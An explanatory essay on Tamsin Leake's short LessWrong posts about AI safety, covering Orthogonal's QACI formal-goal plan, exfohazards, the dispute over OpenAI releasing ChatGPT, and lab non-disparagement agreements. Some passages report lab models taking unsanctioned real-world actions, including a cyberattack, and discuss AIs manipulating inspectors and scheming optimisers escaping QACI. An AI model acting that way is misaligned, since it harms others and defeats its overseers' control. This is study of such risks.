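# Tamsin Leake's short LessWrong posts on AI safety, 2023–2024

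## Who Tamsin Leake is and what the short posts assume

Tamsin Leake is an AI safety researcher and a co-founder of Orthogonal, a small European non-profit that set out in 2023 to solve the alignment problem through theoretical work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want, which takes more than preventing harm. In 2023 and 2024, Leake posted short, blunt remarks on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, about what AI companies were doing wrong, how alignment research should proceed, and how people should spend their time and money on it. The remarks are hard to follow without knowing the picture of the future they assume, which Leake seldom restated.

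Leake first wrote as "carado", on a personal blog and on the forum. On 5 May 2023, carado (2023) laid out the new organisation's strategy in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. A year later, writing under the full name, Leake (2024) urged researchers to keep their findings to themselves in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*. The page of short remarks is still called "carado's Shortform".

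### Orthogonal

Leake announced the organisation Orthogonal in the spring of 2023, in a post cited here as *Orthogonal*. It would work on agent foundations, theoretical research into what goals, agency and rational choice are, with the aim of making alignment possible by design. Leake had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on catastrophic risks, and had found several researchers who intended to join full-time. The most similar organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose view of AI risk Leake largely shared. Other groups might gain time by slowing AI down, and Orthogonal would do "the research that this time is being bought for".

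It stayed small. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey of work in 2023, gave a rough estimate of three full-time people, and listed resources of at least $438,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funder. Leake is the only person named in the entry. The survey's rough estimate for OpenAI's Superalignment team was thirty people and about $100 million of computing power. Three people was normal among theorists, though. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, another attempt at alignment through mathematics, had two.

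Leake worried about exfohazards, meaning information that is safe with its holder but does harm if it spreads, and so did not want all of Orthogonal's work to circulate. The word goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the recipe would not harm the average person and might even profit them, but everyone would be worse off if everyone knew it. He wanted to keep the older word "infohazard" for information that hurts the person who hears it, such as the ending of a novel. In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, the chief example from AI safety is an insight about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do and the research that increases it.

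Leake's post of May 2024 begins, "Basically all ideas/insights/research about AI is potentially exfohazardous". Orthogonal made its posts unlisted by default, so that anyone with the link could read them but the forum left them out of its listings. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* asks researchers not to pass on what a colleague considers exfohazardous, but exempts anyone who already knew the information or later found it independently. In a comment on this exemption, Leake suggested that the duty should ideally come in degrees, so that someone who would have made the discovery a week later would have to keep quiet for a week. Leake was unsure whether people could apply this in practice.

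This secrecy offers little protection. A commenter under *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* doubted that any forum could keep out a determined government's intelligence service. If so, secrecy would mainly hide the insights from everyone except the most capable and dangerous readers.

Leake unlisted some posts "because of wide concerns about people being careless about exfohazards", according to a note on Leake's profile. The public record therefore includes plenty of opinion but an unknown share of the research. Profile pages also list Leake's comments without the posts they answered, so a sentence written to one person can look like a statement of general principles. *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, on LessWrong's sister site the Alignment Forum, gives somewhat more context by including some of the replies Leake received, with names and votes.

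There is little to report about the years since 2024. In November 2024 Leake's profile still listed the role of co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, but the newer version omits it. Comments that seem to postdate the change are about donations and the motives of people at AI labs, and contain no new mathematics. Orthogonal's donation page still carries Leake's founding text almost unchanged, except that it recommends "locked" posts by default where the forum version recommends "unlisted" ones. All this is consistent with an organisation that has become inactive, but also with one that followed its own advice about publishing.

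### The shortform page

A shortform post, or quick take, is a brief LessWrong post that a user makes as a comment on their own running page. On *tmeanen's Shortform* (2024), a typical page kept by another user, only the owner can start a thread, but other users can reply. Entries also appear on the site's general pages for quick takes and for all posts. Readers can cast two separate votes on a comment. One changes its karma, a score for how much readers value the contribution, which helps decide how prominently the site displays it. The other records agreement or disagreement, so a comment can have high karma and a negative agreement score if most voters think it is worth reading but wrong.

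A quick take doesn't need the title or, by custom, the worked-out case that a full post does, and it competes with dozens of others for readers' attention. This encourages writers to state a claim flatly and supply the missing steps if someone objects. Leake's longer comments are full of hedges ("I think (not sure!)" opens one on whether public awareness of AI does more harm than good), while the one-line remarks mostly omit them. Many of the best-known lines are comments under other people's posts rather than shortform posts, so the other person had already set the topic and many of the terms.

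### A goal written in mathematics

Leake's remarks about other people's alignment research are easiest to understand in light of Orthogonal's plan. The plan is to write a goal in mathematics that stays good however hard an AI pursues it, then build an AI that takes such a goal as input and acts on it.

Leake wants an AI's goal written in mathematics because ordinary words leave room for interpretation. If someone tells an AI to make people happy, something has to settle what counts as a person and what counts as happiness. A weak system will probably settle it much as its users would. A superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could search every reading the words permit and find one that is far easier to satisfy. Leake calls such gaps "degrees of freedom", through which the machine can pick whichever values "make its job easiest". A fully formal expression leaves no such choice,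 since it gives the same result whoever computes it and whatever concepts they think in.

Under the plan, a proposed goal passes the test if an oracle with unlimited computing power would act well when given that goal. The remaining task is then to design a machine with finite resources that comes close enough. The test doesn't show how to build that machine, and an AI that takes a formula as its goal is a different kind of system from a language model trained on text.

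Nobody knows how to write "what people want" as a formula, either. Leake's posts on QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) describe a way around this. *The QACI alignment plan*, her index of those posts, gives the pronunciation as "quashy". QACI defines the goal by referring to a person. Suppose a computer generates a gigabyte of random data one morning and gives it to a researcher, who stores a gigabyte of text in reply by evening. The random data is meaningless, but it is so long that it occurs nowhere else, so it identifies that person on that day. The goal can then refer to what the researcher would have stored by evening if the data had instead contained the question "what should the AI maximise?" A day is too short to answer that, so the researcher may reply with an instruction to run the day again with the notes so far in place of the question. A second counterfactual copy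 of the researcher reads the notes, adds to them and passes them on, and this continues until a copy returns a finished goal in formal mathematics. The number of days isn't fixed in advance, and a copy may start several new ones at once.

Leake liked that the set-up involves no AI. One could have explained it before the industrial revolution as a magical power to send messages to one's past self at one fixed moment. The AI then has to estimate where the chain of days would end, and it will be uncertain. Let M be a hypothesis about the person and the world, P(M) its probability, and U(M, A) the value that the goal returned under M gives to an action A. The AI should choose the action that maximizes the sum of P(M) × U(M, A) over all the hypotheses.

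Leake contrasts this with acting only on the most likely hypothesis. In a made-up example, the most likely hypothesis has a probability of 40 per cent, and under it clearing a forest is worth +10. The other 60 per cent is spread over several hypotheses under which clearing it is worth −100. An AI that acts only on the most likely hypothesis clears the forest. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56, so if doing nothing is worth zero, an AI that follows Leake's rule does not clear it. In *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, wrote out the mathematics of the goal and believed that they had filled in most of the critical details.

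Leake intends QACI as a way to carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's older proposal that a powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. The chain of days provides that extra time, since the copies can pass on their notes for as long as they need without a rival laboratory finishing first.

But the chain extrapolates one person or a small group, whereas CEV usually extrapolates humanity. Leake's answer is to choose someone who wants everyone's values satisfied, because fulfilling that person's wishes then fulfils everyone's. This turns much of the problem of choosing a goal into a recruitment problem, which is to "find someone smart and reasonable and likely to have good goal-content integrity", meaning someone whose aims would survive the process. Leake concedes that many people would fail at this but thinks a few, perhaps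 at MIRI, would not. The plan therefore depends heavily on choosing the right person. ESP, which Leake later worked on alongside QACI, is also restricted to one person or a small group.

### Four premises

In the short posts, Leake assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, even without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a powerful enough machine would take them, including the ones people need to stay alive. In a comment on the idea of inspecting such a machine's internals, Leake wrote that once powerful optimisers exist, "they'll just quickly eat us". Leake also warned there that current AIs are not representative of such machines. If so, the behaviour of today's models, good or bad, is weak evidence for or against the premise.

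Leake also thinks it may happen soon. In its announcement, Orthogonal used the phrase "short timelines (months to years)" for the period in which it expected to make significant progress, but a group that thought it had forty years would not have planned in months. In another comment, Leake hoped that persuading the current heads of the major AI labs might be almost enough, "my timelines being this short". More than three years have passed since the announcement, but "months to years" is hard to score as a forecast because "years" has no stated end.

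Leake also assumes that humanity gets one attempt, writing in a remark about money that "Either we die or we get a utopia". A longer comment gives the argument. Over enough time, any flaw in the world that superintelligence leaves behind either grows until it consumes everything, which is a slower extinction, or is small enough for aligned machines and people to eliminate together. A flaw that did neither forever would need "a very fragile equilibrium". Leake made the same point more provocatively at the start of a longer post, claiming that engineering determines almost everything about the future, while power, economics and politics, which seem important from history, determine very little.

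The argument is decent about the very long run. It gives less support to the claim that the first serious failure must be the last, and the idea that humanity gets only one attempt depends on that claim. Someone who expects early failures to be local, with time to learn from them and repair the damage, can accept the whole argument about equilibria and still think humanity will get several tries. A good part of the quarrel over Leake's remarks is about whether humanity could recover from a first serious failure.

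If all three hold, time is the scarce resource. "We want to buy time", Leake wrote in an exchange about tools that help people work with AI, conceding that the world would eventually find out what AI can do but insisting that later was better. Leake even describes CEV as "a way to have infinite time to solve the necessary problems". The premise also means judging a company by whether its products bring the deadline closer. A chatbot that harms none of its users can still do that if it draws money and talent into building something stronger. Leake's biggest criticism of OpenAI was of this kind.

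## Was it wrong to release ChatGPT to the public?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its GPT language models, in November 2022. Leake objected more to the product than to the models. Leake thought OpenAI could have kept the models in-house, and that the public would then have paid much less attention to AI while researchers worked on alignment.

Leake argued twice in *carado's Shortform* in 2024 that OpenAI was wrong to release ChatGPT. In the harsher post, Leake called the company "unambiguously evil", however good its alignment plans might be, because marketing a public product had got people excited about AI and led some of them to found labs that were "completely dismissive of safety". Leake wrote the other post while people were finding out that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. Leake was surprised that anyone was "updating only now",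 or revising their opinion of the company, when it had already done something worse in full view. Leake accused OpenAI of "devastating the commons in order to make a quick buck" by creating a competitive market for chatbots and so cutting the time everyone has to solve alignment.

The commons here is time, which all alignment researchers draw on. A company that starts a race uses up other people's share while keeping the revenue. OpenAI's own safety work doesn't justify the release, because on Leake's premises any lab it draws into the race could kill everyone.

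One commenter thought "almost certainly misguided" would be fairer than "evil". Another, Mateusz Bagiński, asked for the claim to be restated without the word "evil". A reply, evidently Leake's, defined it as pursuing short-term profits in a way that non-negligibly raises the risk that everyone dies. By that definition, the charge depends on whether the release raised the risk and whether profit was the motive. A third commenter, kave, agreed that OpenAI was doing evil by creating hype, but thought Leake had been too quick to dismiss the idea that alignment research might need large profits.

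### What OpenAI expected

Two commenters replied that OpenAI hadn't expected ChatGPT to become so popular. One of them, Ebenezer Dukakis, thought the company had simply been releasing "cool demos". OpenAI's later behaviour fits this account. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, notes that the company took six months to release an iPhone app and eight to release an Android one. A company with a plan to capture a consumer market would probably have moved faster.

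Leake answered that causing such an outcome by accident would still be evidence of "vast irresponsibility". That's fair if OpenAI should have foreseen it, and the company did have some warning. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that when OpenAI launched GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model for fear of misuse and showed a demo to selected news outlets, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. So the company knew that even a language model that often lapsed into gibberish after a few paragraphs could make headlines. But a worldwide race is a much bigger reaction than headlines, and nobody in the thread cited a forecast of one from 2022.

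The accident defence applies only to the launch, though. Whatever OpenAI expected in November 2022, it could see ChatGPT's effects within months and kept selling it. Leake's complaint about marketing is much stronger against that later decision.

Leake also wrote that there was no good reason for the release except greed. OpenAI gives another reason, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from how people use it and improves its safety measures. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accepted the general idea but objected to a company post that treated the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake. He feared a rule under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Nolan that the method works best when each new system differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of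 OpenAI's systems. Iterative deployment is a real reason, so "except greed" goes too far, but it doesn't answer Leake's main complaint, because learning about the faults in OpenAI's own model doesn't slow its competitors.

One long reply blamed other people. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike had led the research on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF made language models good at following instructions, and the commenter thought it was then predictable that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would use that success to raise money. The commenter dated the choice to focus on language models to 2016 or 2017, which looks early, since GPT-2 came out only in 2019. But an alignment technique did help make ChatGPT possible, which fits Leake's advice to alignment researchers to stop publishing.

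Leike at least came to share some of Leake's worries. In April 2023, Leike asked whether people could pause and think before they "scramble to deeply integrate LLMs everywhere in the economy" (quoted in Willison 2023). Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen sources told Fortune that the company had never given Leike's team the 20 per cent of its computing power it had promised.

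### What would have happened without the release

Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a safer company can be right to release a product if a rival would soon release something similar and going first diverts attention and money from that rival. Stein-Perlman didn't think this described OpenAI, but thought Leake had ruled it out too easily. Another commenter thought it did describe OpenAI, because Google would otherwise have been in its position.

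A third commenter estimated that OpenAI's technical lead was worth about one generation of hardware, or two to three years. The commenter wrote that Meta had built a $10 billion data centre to recommend videos, and that it happened to be enough to catch up with GPT-4. The commenter meant that the release had changed little. But if Leake's short timelines are right, two or three years could be most of the time left.

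The response to ChatGPT's release was large. Narayanan describes Google and Microsoft as having "shoved AI into everything in a panicked race", without asking which products would benefit. Within months Elon Musk was recruiting a team to build a rival to OpenAI, with "woke AI" rather than unsafe AI as the stated target. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models, rose in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after the release. This supports Leake's claim that ChatGPT set off a rush, but it doesn't show whether a Google chatbot would have set off the same rush a year later.

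The claim that the new labs were "completely dismissive" of safety has less support. Musk's recruiting shows only that safety wasn't the advertised motive. Labs that do care about safety may provide better evidence for Leake's view. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, criticises Anthropic, which many people regard as a leader on safety. According to the supplement, Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them. MIRI shares most of Leake's premises and is not a neutral judge. Still, if competition has this effect on a careful company, counting only careless newcomers understates the harm.

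A commenter called Morphism thought OpenAI was "defecting on an epistemic prisoner's dilemma" rather than evil. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the epistemic version, the players want the same outcome but disagree about the facts. If each acts on its own beliefs, the result is worse, by both players' beliefs, than a compromise would have been.

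The companies' recent statements partly fit this picture. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that they were asking for outside restraint in September 2026. But it also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that felt trapped in a race would have little reason to fight rules that also bind its rivals.

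### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

Seth Herd complained that Leake had ignored OpenAI's own argument for hurrying, which Altman had set out in a company blog post in February 2023. Altman thought that "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, would be slower if it began sooner, because there would be less of a "compute overhang". If someone discovers how to build human-level AI while chips are scarce, they can run only a few copies, and they have to wait for more chips to be made before they can make the system much bigger. If the same discovery comes after fifteen more years of chip-making, they can run it on an enormous scale at once. An early start would therefore give people more time to notice problems and respond.

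Herd thought this was correct but still had to be weighed against the case for doing more alignment research first, and didn't find either argument clearly stronger. Herd also argued that humanity wasn't going to pause for generations in any case, so a plan that needed such a pause was a bad one.

Less than a year after the blog post, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more chips. Herd conceded that this cast doubt on Altman's sincerity, but not on the argument. However, the argument requires AI to arrive before the chips do, and ChatGPT's success sped up both. Owners can also move chips that now serve chatbots to a stronger system when one appears. The argument may justify early research, but it is a poor defence of releasing a hugely popular product.

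Herd also argued that many people want AI soon for selfish reasons, since it might save them and those they love from a painful death. The commenter Amalthea replied that even a selfish person has reason to stop something likely to kill them. Herd then brought up *AI is easy to control*, in which Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue from the success of RLHF that the risk of extinction from AI is below 1 per cent. Herd thought the essay was wrong, partly because it treats misalignment as the only risk, but that reasonable people could believe it and press ahead. Amalthea took this to show that the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is, and had little to do with whether people are utilitarians, who count everyone's welfare equally.

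Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year delay gives a person a 10 per cent chance of dying from something that a well-behaved AI would have cured. Let p be the risk that AI kills everyone if nobody delays, and q the lower risk after ten more years of research. The person survives with probability 1 − p without the delay and 0.9 × (1 − q) with it. If p is 1 per cent, the delay lowers the person's chance of survival from 99 to 90 per cent even if it removes the AI risk entirely. If p is 50 per cent, the delay improves the person's chance of survival once q falls below about 44 per cent.

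So Amalthea is right that the difficulty of alignment decides the question for a selfish person. But Herd has a point when the risk is low, because someone who also counts all future generations might accept the delay to remove even a 1 per cent risk. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the risk of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. On these figures, a selfish researcher with that estimate would go ahead.

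The belief that people can keep AI under control still has serious defenders. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay, argues that AI can remain a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. But recent events have made it harder to argue that keeping AI under control is "easy". Fortune (2026) reported in September that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents were far less serious than extinction, but RLHF was supposed to make such behaviour rare.

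### More racing or more caution

Leake's objection to ChatGPT is part of a wider argument about who should get AI tools and ideas first. Leake made that argument in comments on another person's post, *Cyborging should be open*, about "cyborg tools", software that helps a person think and write together with an AI. Leake wanted alignment researchers to get these tools, insights about AI, and even chatbots before the public did. Some people who learn how powerful AI is will be frightened, and others will want to build it. Leake tentatively guessed that the builders would do more damage than the frightened people could prevent, because one sufficiently capable builder is enough to kill everyone. Leake also argued that if nobody advertises AI's power, more of the people who know about it will be those who thought hard about it on their own.

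The post's greater concern is discourse lag, the gap between what AI can do and what people discussing it believe it can do. The post defines this lag as a model's capability multiplied by the difference between how much the best possible interface would amplify it and how much the current one does. By that formula, the lag grows as models improve, even if the interfaces stay the same. The post compares hidden capability to water behind a dam and warns that when the dam bursts, humanity would face a power it had no chance to prepare for.

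Leake answered that the aim was to buy time, and the author partly agreed. Experiments with good tools could produce insights that help make models stronger, as had happened with chain of thought, the technique of having a model reason in steps. The author now thought it was bad that the tools helped both capabilities and alignment, and that the code should be released only if it helped alignment overwhelmingly more.

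ChatGPT's release tested this disagreement on a large scale, and both effects appeared. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* cites a Pew survey from August 2023 in which more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. States have since considered mandatory audits. In July 2026, according to Fortune, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter of concern. All this would have been unlikely if OpenAI had kept the technology to itself.

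Leake could accept all these facts, since the argument is that caution matters less than racing. But that is true only if cautious people can't stop a reckless builder. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested a way to stop one. Nobody could continue the race at close to its present pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. Governments could restrict both, though they would need voters who had heard of the problem. The labs were still asking for someone to slow them down in September 2026, so racing has prevailed over caution so far.

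### The concealed agreements

Several commenters told Leake that the 2024 dispute was not about irresponsibility. One had believed six months earlier that OpenAI's leaders were misguided but well-meaning, and now trusted them much less. The commenter who blamed the RLHF researchers had also assumed that OpenAI was roughly doing its best, until learning that former employees had promised not to criticise the company and couldn't even mention the promise. Outsiders had taken the former employees' silence as a good sign.

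This is a good answer to "updating only now", and Leake doesn't seem to have replied to it. Someone could reasonably have excused the release of ChatGPT because they assumed insiders would speak up if the company became dangerous. The agreements removed the basis for that assumption.

The same commenter expected to find similar agreements at other labs, especially Anthropic. Later in 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. He was relying on private information. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements, had begun removing them on 1 June, and would let anyone who had signed one say so. The co-founder called some of the old agreements "unclear" about secrecy,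 but a former employee answered that theirs had been very explicit.

The prediction was therefore right about the secrecy, but the pressure on staff was much weaker than at OpenAI, whose agreements had put vested equity (shares that employees had already earned) at risk. Anthropic said it had never done this, and Habryka knew of no case where it had. A start-up founder in the thread estimated that someone who refused such a severance agreement would typically lose a few weeks' or months' pay. One former employee who had signed a secret agreement didn't think Anthropic had behaved that badly.

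### Greed, folly and blame

In a comment probably written after 2024, Leake described the heads of AI labs as "suicidal fools" more than as villains. People expect a corporation to serve itself, whether or not that harms the public. They find it hard to believe that one would act against everyone's interests, including its own, so they assume the danger can't be real. Leake's "vague best guess" was that a clear-headed person would refuse the job, because the money isn't worth the added chance of dying soon. But once people have the job, they can easily find reasons to think it is safe, or enjoy the money and not think about the risk.

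A commenter in another LessWrong debate drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the heads of AI companies have the best possible incentive to be careful because they have families and would die with everyone else. The commenter compared them to a king who takes the same vaccine as his subjects. Someone replied that this incentive works for a vaccine that kills within a week, but much less well when the harm is uncertain and years away and the reward is immediate.

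Leake's account is plausible for people who have convinced themselves that AI is safe, but it fits others less well. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that many lab leaders openly acknowledge the danger and say they have reconciled themselves to it. Krueger listed money among their motives, along with the belief that someone else will build AI anyway and, for some, a wish to see AI replace humanity. Someone who expects a rival to build the same machine doesn't think quitting would make them safer, so going ahead isn't necessarily foolish, even from a selfish point of view.

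In 2025 LessWrong users argued again over the word "evil", this time about individual employees. Geoffrey Miller wanted people to stigmatise and ostracise those who build advanced AI. He argued that a decade of polite persuasion had failed, and that nobody would believe warnings of extinction from people who stayed friends with those responsible. The commenter TsviBT was willing to call the work evil, but not everyone who did it, because that would make it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Leake's 2024 posts are closer to TsviBT's position, since they condemn a company for a particular act.

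An alignment researcher at OpenAI joined the discussion after other commenters brought up Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Much of the researcher's extended family had died in the Holocaust, and the comparison did not make them want to talk to the people making it. Another participant replied that if the risk was close to as high as they believed, lab staff were taking part in the worst atrocity in history. This participant still respected staff who acted as though their mistakes could do unprecedented harm.

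## Can alignment be solved by theory before powerful AI exists?

Leake wanted OpenAI to keep its models in-house to give alignment researchers more time. That time is much less useful if they need more powerful models to make progress. Leake thought they could do a great deal without such models, by working out mathematically what goals a powerful AI should have. Three very short posts show what she thought alignment required and what could wait.

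### Three short remarks

Leake wrote that "AI safety is easy", because deleting an AI guarantees that it won't end the world, but that alignment is hard. The joke separates safety from alignment, which people often treat as the same aim. Deleting an AI prevents it from doing harm, but it also loses any good the AI could have done and doesn't stop anyone else from building another. A commenter, quetzal_rainbow, preferred "don't build it", since things can get complicated once there is something to delete. Leake accepted this, but had written the remark for people who ask how to make an existing AI safe.

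The commenter ryan_greenblatt saw a trade-off between safety and usefulness. For any level of safety there is a limit to how useful an AI can be, and the aim is to raise that limit. Leaving powerful AI unused is very safe but not very useful, and alignment is one of several ways to get more of both. On this view partial progress helps, because an AI that nobody fully trusts may still do valuable work with safeguards in place. Leake's premise that humanity gets one attempt leaves much less room for partial progress.

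The rollercoaster remark is about what it means for an AI to share someone's values. Suppose Leake wants only to ride a rollercoaster. She prefers a world where only she rides to one where only the AI rides. An AI that copied her wish word for word, "I want to go on a rollercoaster", would prefer the second world, because "I" would now refer to the AI. An aligned AI has to rank the worlds as she does, so it must want Tamsin Leake to ride. An AI can therefore resemble a person closely without being aligned with them, since a perfect copy of a selfish person would put its own interests first.

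Dagon, another commenter, agreed and worried that talk of aggregate "human values" obscures how personal and competitive people's wishes are. If two people each want to win the same race, no outcome satisfies both, however well the AI understands them.

Leake also wrote that the moral patienthood of current AI systems, meaning whether their interests count morally for their own sake, is "basically irrelevant to the future". Leake argued that, whether or not today's chatbots can suffer, an aligned superintelligence would make itself as much of a moral patient as people wanted, and a misaligned one would do whatever best served its own goal.

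This assumes that an aligned AI would correct people's earlier moral mistakes. The commenter nikola doubted that, arguing that if people get used to treating language models however they like, and millions of AI agents then do valuable work, many people will have a financial reason to resist treating them better. An AI aligned with such a society might preserve that society's indifference forever. nikola was mainly worried about alignment without anything like CEV, which could let people's values improve before the AI acted on them. Leake's plan includes CEV, so the objection is stronger against other people's plans than against hers.

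Wei Dai suggested that if today's systems count morally, developers may find no way to make highly capable ones that don't, and that this could change the future a lot. He compared this to slavery, which people had to end once they accepted that slaves were moral patients, because they couldn't breed slaves who weren't. Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Leake about the long term but thought it would be nice not to make the world worse in the meantime.

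Leake's own view of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also makes "irrelevant" too strong. In a comment on whose values a powerful AI should satisfy, Leake wrote that any AIs that exist at the time and are moral patients should get a fair share of the future, and that moral patients who no longer exist should count too. If so, whether today's systems are moral patients affects how the future is divided. But people wouldn't have to answer that question now, since they could leave it to the extrapolation.

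*My position on "AI welfare"*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a conclusion close to Leake's by comparing magnitudes. If humanity survives and spreads through space, the future could be worth far more than 10⁶⁰ happy human lives, while near-term AI suffering would amount to far less than 10²⁰. The author therefore wouldn't give up any chance of survival to prevent that suffering. The author also considers lock-in very unlikely, because training language models has little in common with deciding what to fill the universe with, but calls this the questionable step in the argument.

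It matters a lot because the same huge numbers apply to lock-in. A one-in-a-billion chance that early habits ruin a hundredth of the future means an expected loss of 10⁴⁹ lives, far more than 10²⁰. To show that safety work should come first, the author would need to compare how much a year of work on each problem reduces the chances of lock-in and extinction. Safety work may well come first, but the small scale of present suffering would not be the reason.

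### Writing the goal by hand

Leake distrusts goals stated in ordinary language because a superintelligence could choose whichever reading was easiest to satisfy. To avoid this, a commenter suggested starting with a description in English of QACI, Leake's method for deriving a goal from a person's counterfactual answers. A capable AI would form its own concept of what the description meant, and researchers could find that concept inside the AI and make it the AI's goal.

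The suggestion relies on natural latents, which are concepts that different minds should arrive at independently. One example is the bias of a coin that has been tossed a thousand times. Either half of the tosses is enough to estimate the bias, and once someone knows the bias, knowing the first half doesn't help them predict the second. Two observers who think very differently would probably both find the bias a useful concept. If "what this person would answer" is also a natural latent, an AI might have that concept in roughly the form that people do.

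Leake said she did not really understand natural latents, but expected them to be too weak to keep a goal fixed while an AI became vastly more intelligent. She also thought researchers would have to inspect the AI after it had formed the concept but before it was optimising hard enough to kill them or to design its internals to manipulate anyone who looked. Otherwise, the AI would have to be corrigible (willing to let its operators correct it or shut it down) despite already being powerful. But if researchers could build such an AI, they could have it take orders from a person and do without QACI, at least at first.

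Leake's usual response to such schemes was to ask whether people had tried formalising the goal by hand first, since "it feels like we've barely tried". That lack of effort is a good reason to try, given that a few theorists cost very little to employ. But it's weak evidence that they would succeed, because many problems that turn out to be impossible have also had little work done on them.

Leake claims that current AIs are unlike the powerful optimisers to come. If that's true, experiments on today's models may teach researchers little about the dangerous ones, which is a reason to favour theory. But theorists would also have nothing to test their ideas on, and might not find out that a definition is wrong until a superintelligence acts on it.

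Language models have weakened one part of the case for formal goals. A commenter under *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* argued that learning to predict text had been enough to give models robust abstractions about human values, so people may not need to write those values out as a formula. Another commenter replied that a superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips would also understand what people want but wouldn't care. Both are right, which shifts the difficulty from describing the goal to making the AI adopt it. A formula doesn't solve that problem either, since someone still has to build an AI that takes the formula as its goal.

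### Whether alignment research needs profits and advanced models

When Leake condemned the release of ChatGPT, she anticipated the defence that solving alignment takes huge profits. She answered that researchers had "nowhere near exhausted" the work they could do without them. The commenter kave pointed out that this doesn't follow. Even if cheap research remains and is all worth doing, it may not be enough to solve alignment. kave added that Leake's argument also depends on how long everyone would have had if OpenAI had held back. If another company would have built dangerous AI soon anyway, the cheap research might not have been finished in time. Someone else in the dispute thought that anyone able to build a successful AI lab could probably get rich without raising the risk of extinction.

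The commenter O O thought having models to study mattered more than money. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, seemed much more practical to O O after ChatGPT. If alignment turns out to be mainly an engineering problem, O O didn't see how anyone could make meaningful progress without precursors of the dangerous systems. Seth Herd saw little reason to think engineering would be enough without theory, but agreed that good theory depends partly on knowing what kind of system it describes. Herd therefore thought there was a strong argument that recent progress had sped up alignment as much as capabilities.

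Even so, Herd thought it would be far better to do all the possible alignment work before advancing capabilities. This is the strongest point on Leake's side. Another commenter, pathos_bot, argued that effort on alignment grows with total investment in AI. But if an investment boom doubles the yearly effort and halves the time left, researchers get no more work done before powerful AI arrives. The boom helps only if better models make each year of research more productive, as O O believed they did.

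### A hostile computation inside QACI

Adele Lopez found a gap in Leake's theory. In QACI, the counterfactual researcher can reply with plain text or with an instruction to run a computation of any size and use the result. Lopez asked what would stop a large computation from becoming an optimiser with its own aims, which might try to "hack its way out" and take control of the answer that the real AI acts on. For example, a researcher might ask for the best plan a huge search could find and get one that served the search process instead.

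Leake answered "Nothing fundamentally", but said the user has to be careful about which computations to run. Lopez replied that knowing how to do this seemed like a big part of having solved alignment.

Leake then suggested that the counterfactual researchers could be careful by avoiding large computations altogether. They could also wait until they had proofs that every large computation they ran was safe, or until they had very slowly built a corrigible, aligned AI of their own, as the far more careful civilisation of dath ilan does in Yudkowsky's fiction.

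Lopez is right that QACI leaves much of the alignment problem unsolved. It leaves the problem to people who have as many days as they need and no competitors, which is a real advantage if they are disciplined. But one careless instruction anywhere in the chain could ruin the result, so the researcher needs excellent technical judgement as well as good values. The plan also assumes that a person working alone with notes can solve the problem, which is close to what Leake and her critics disagree about.

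To estimate what the researcher would have written, the real AI has to consider many hypotheses about that person. A related danger is that some of these hypotheses could contain scheming optimisers that predict well until a wrong prediction serves their aims. Leake's later proposal, ESP (epistemic state prior), would describe the person only by how strongly they believe various statements. Leake hoped that a schemer would need a stranger and more complex set of beliefs than an honest person, so the AI would consider it less likely. She offered only a sketch of the mathematics.

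A more cautious design would have the AI act only when the action is allowed under all of the AI's hypotheses. Leake objected that any reasonable action would probably be forbidden under at least one hypothesis, so the AI might never do anything.

### Hard or easy alignment

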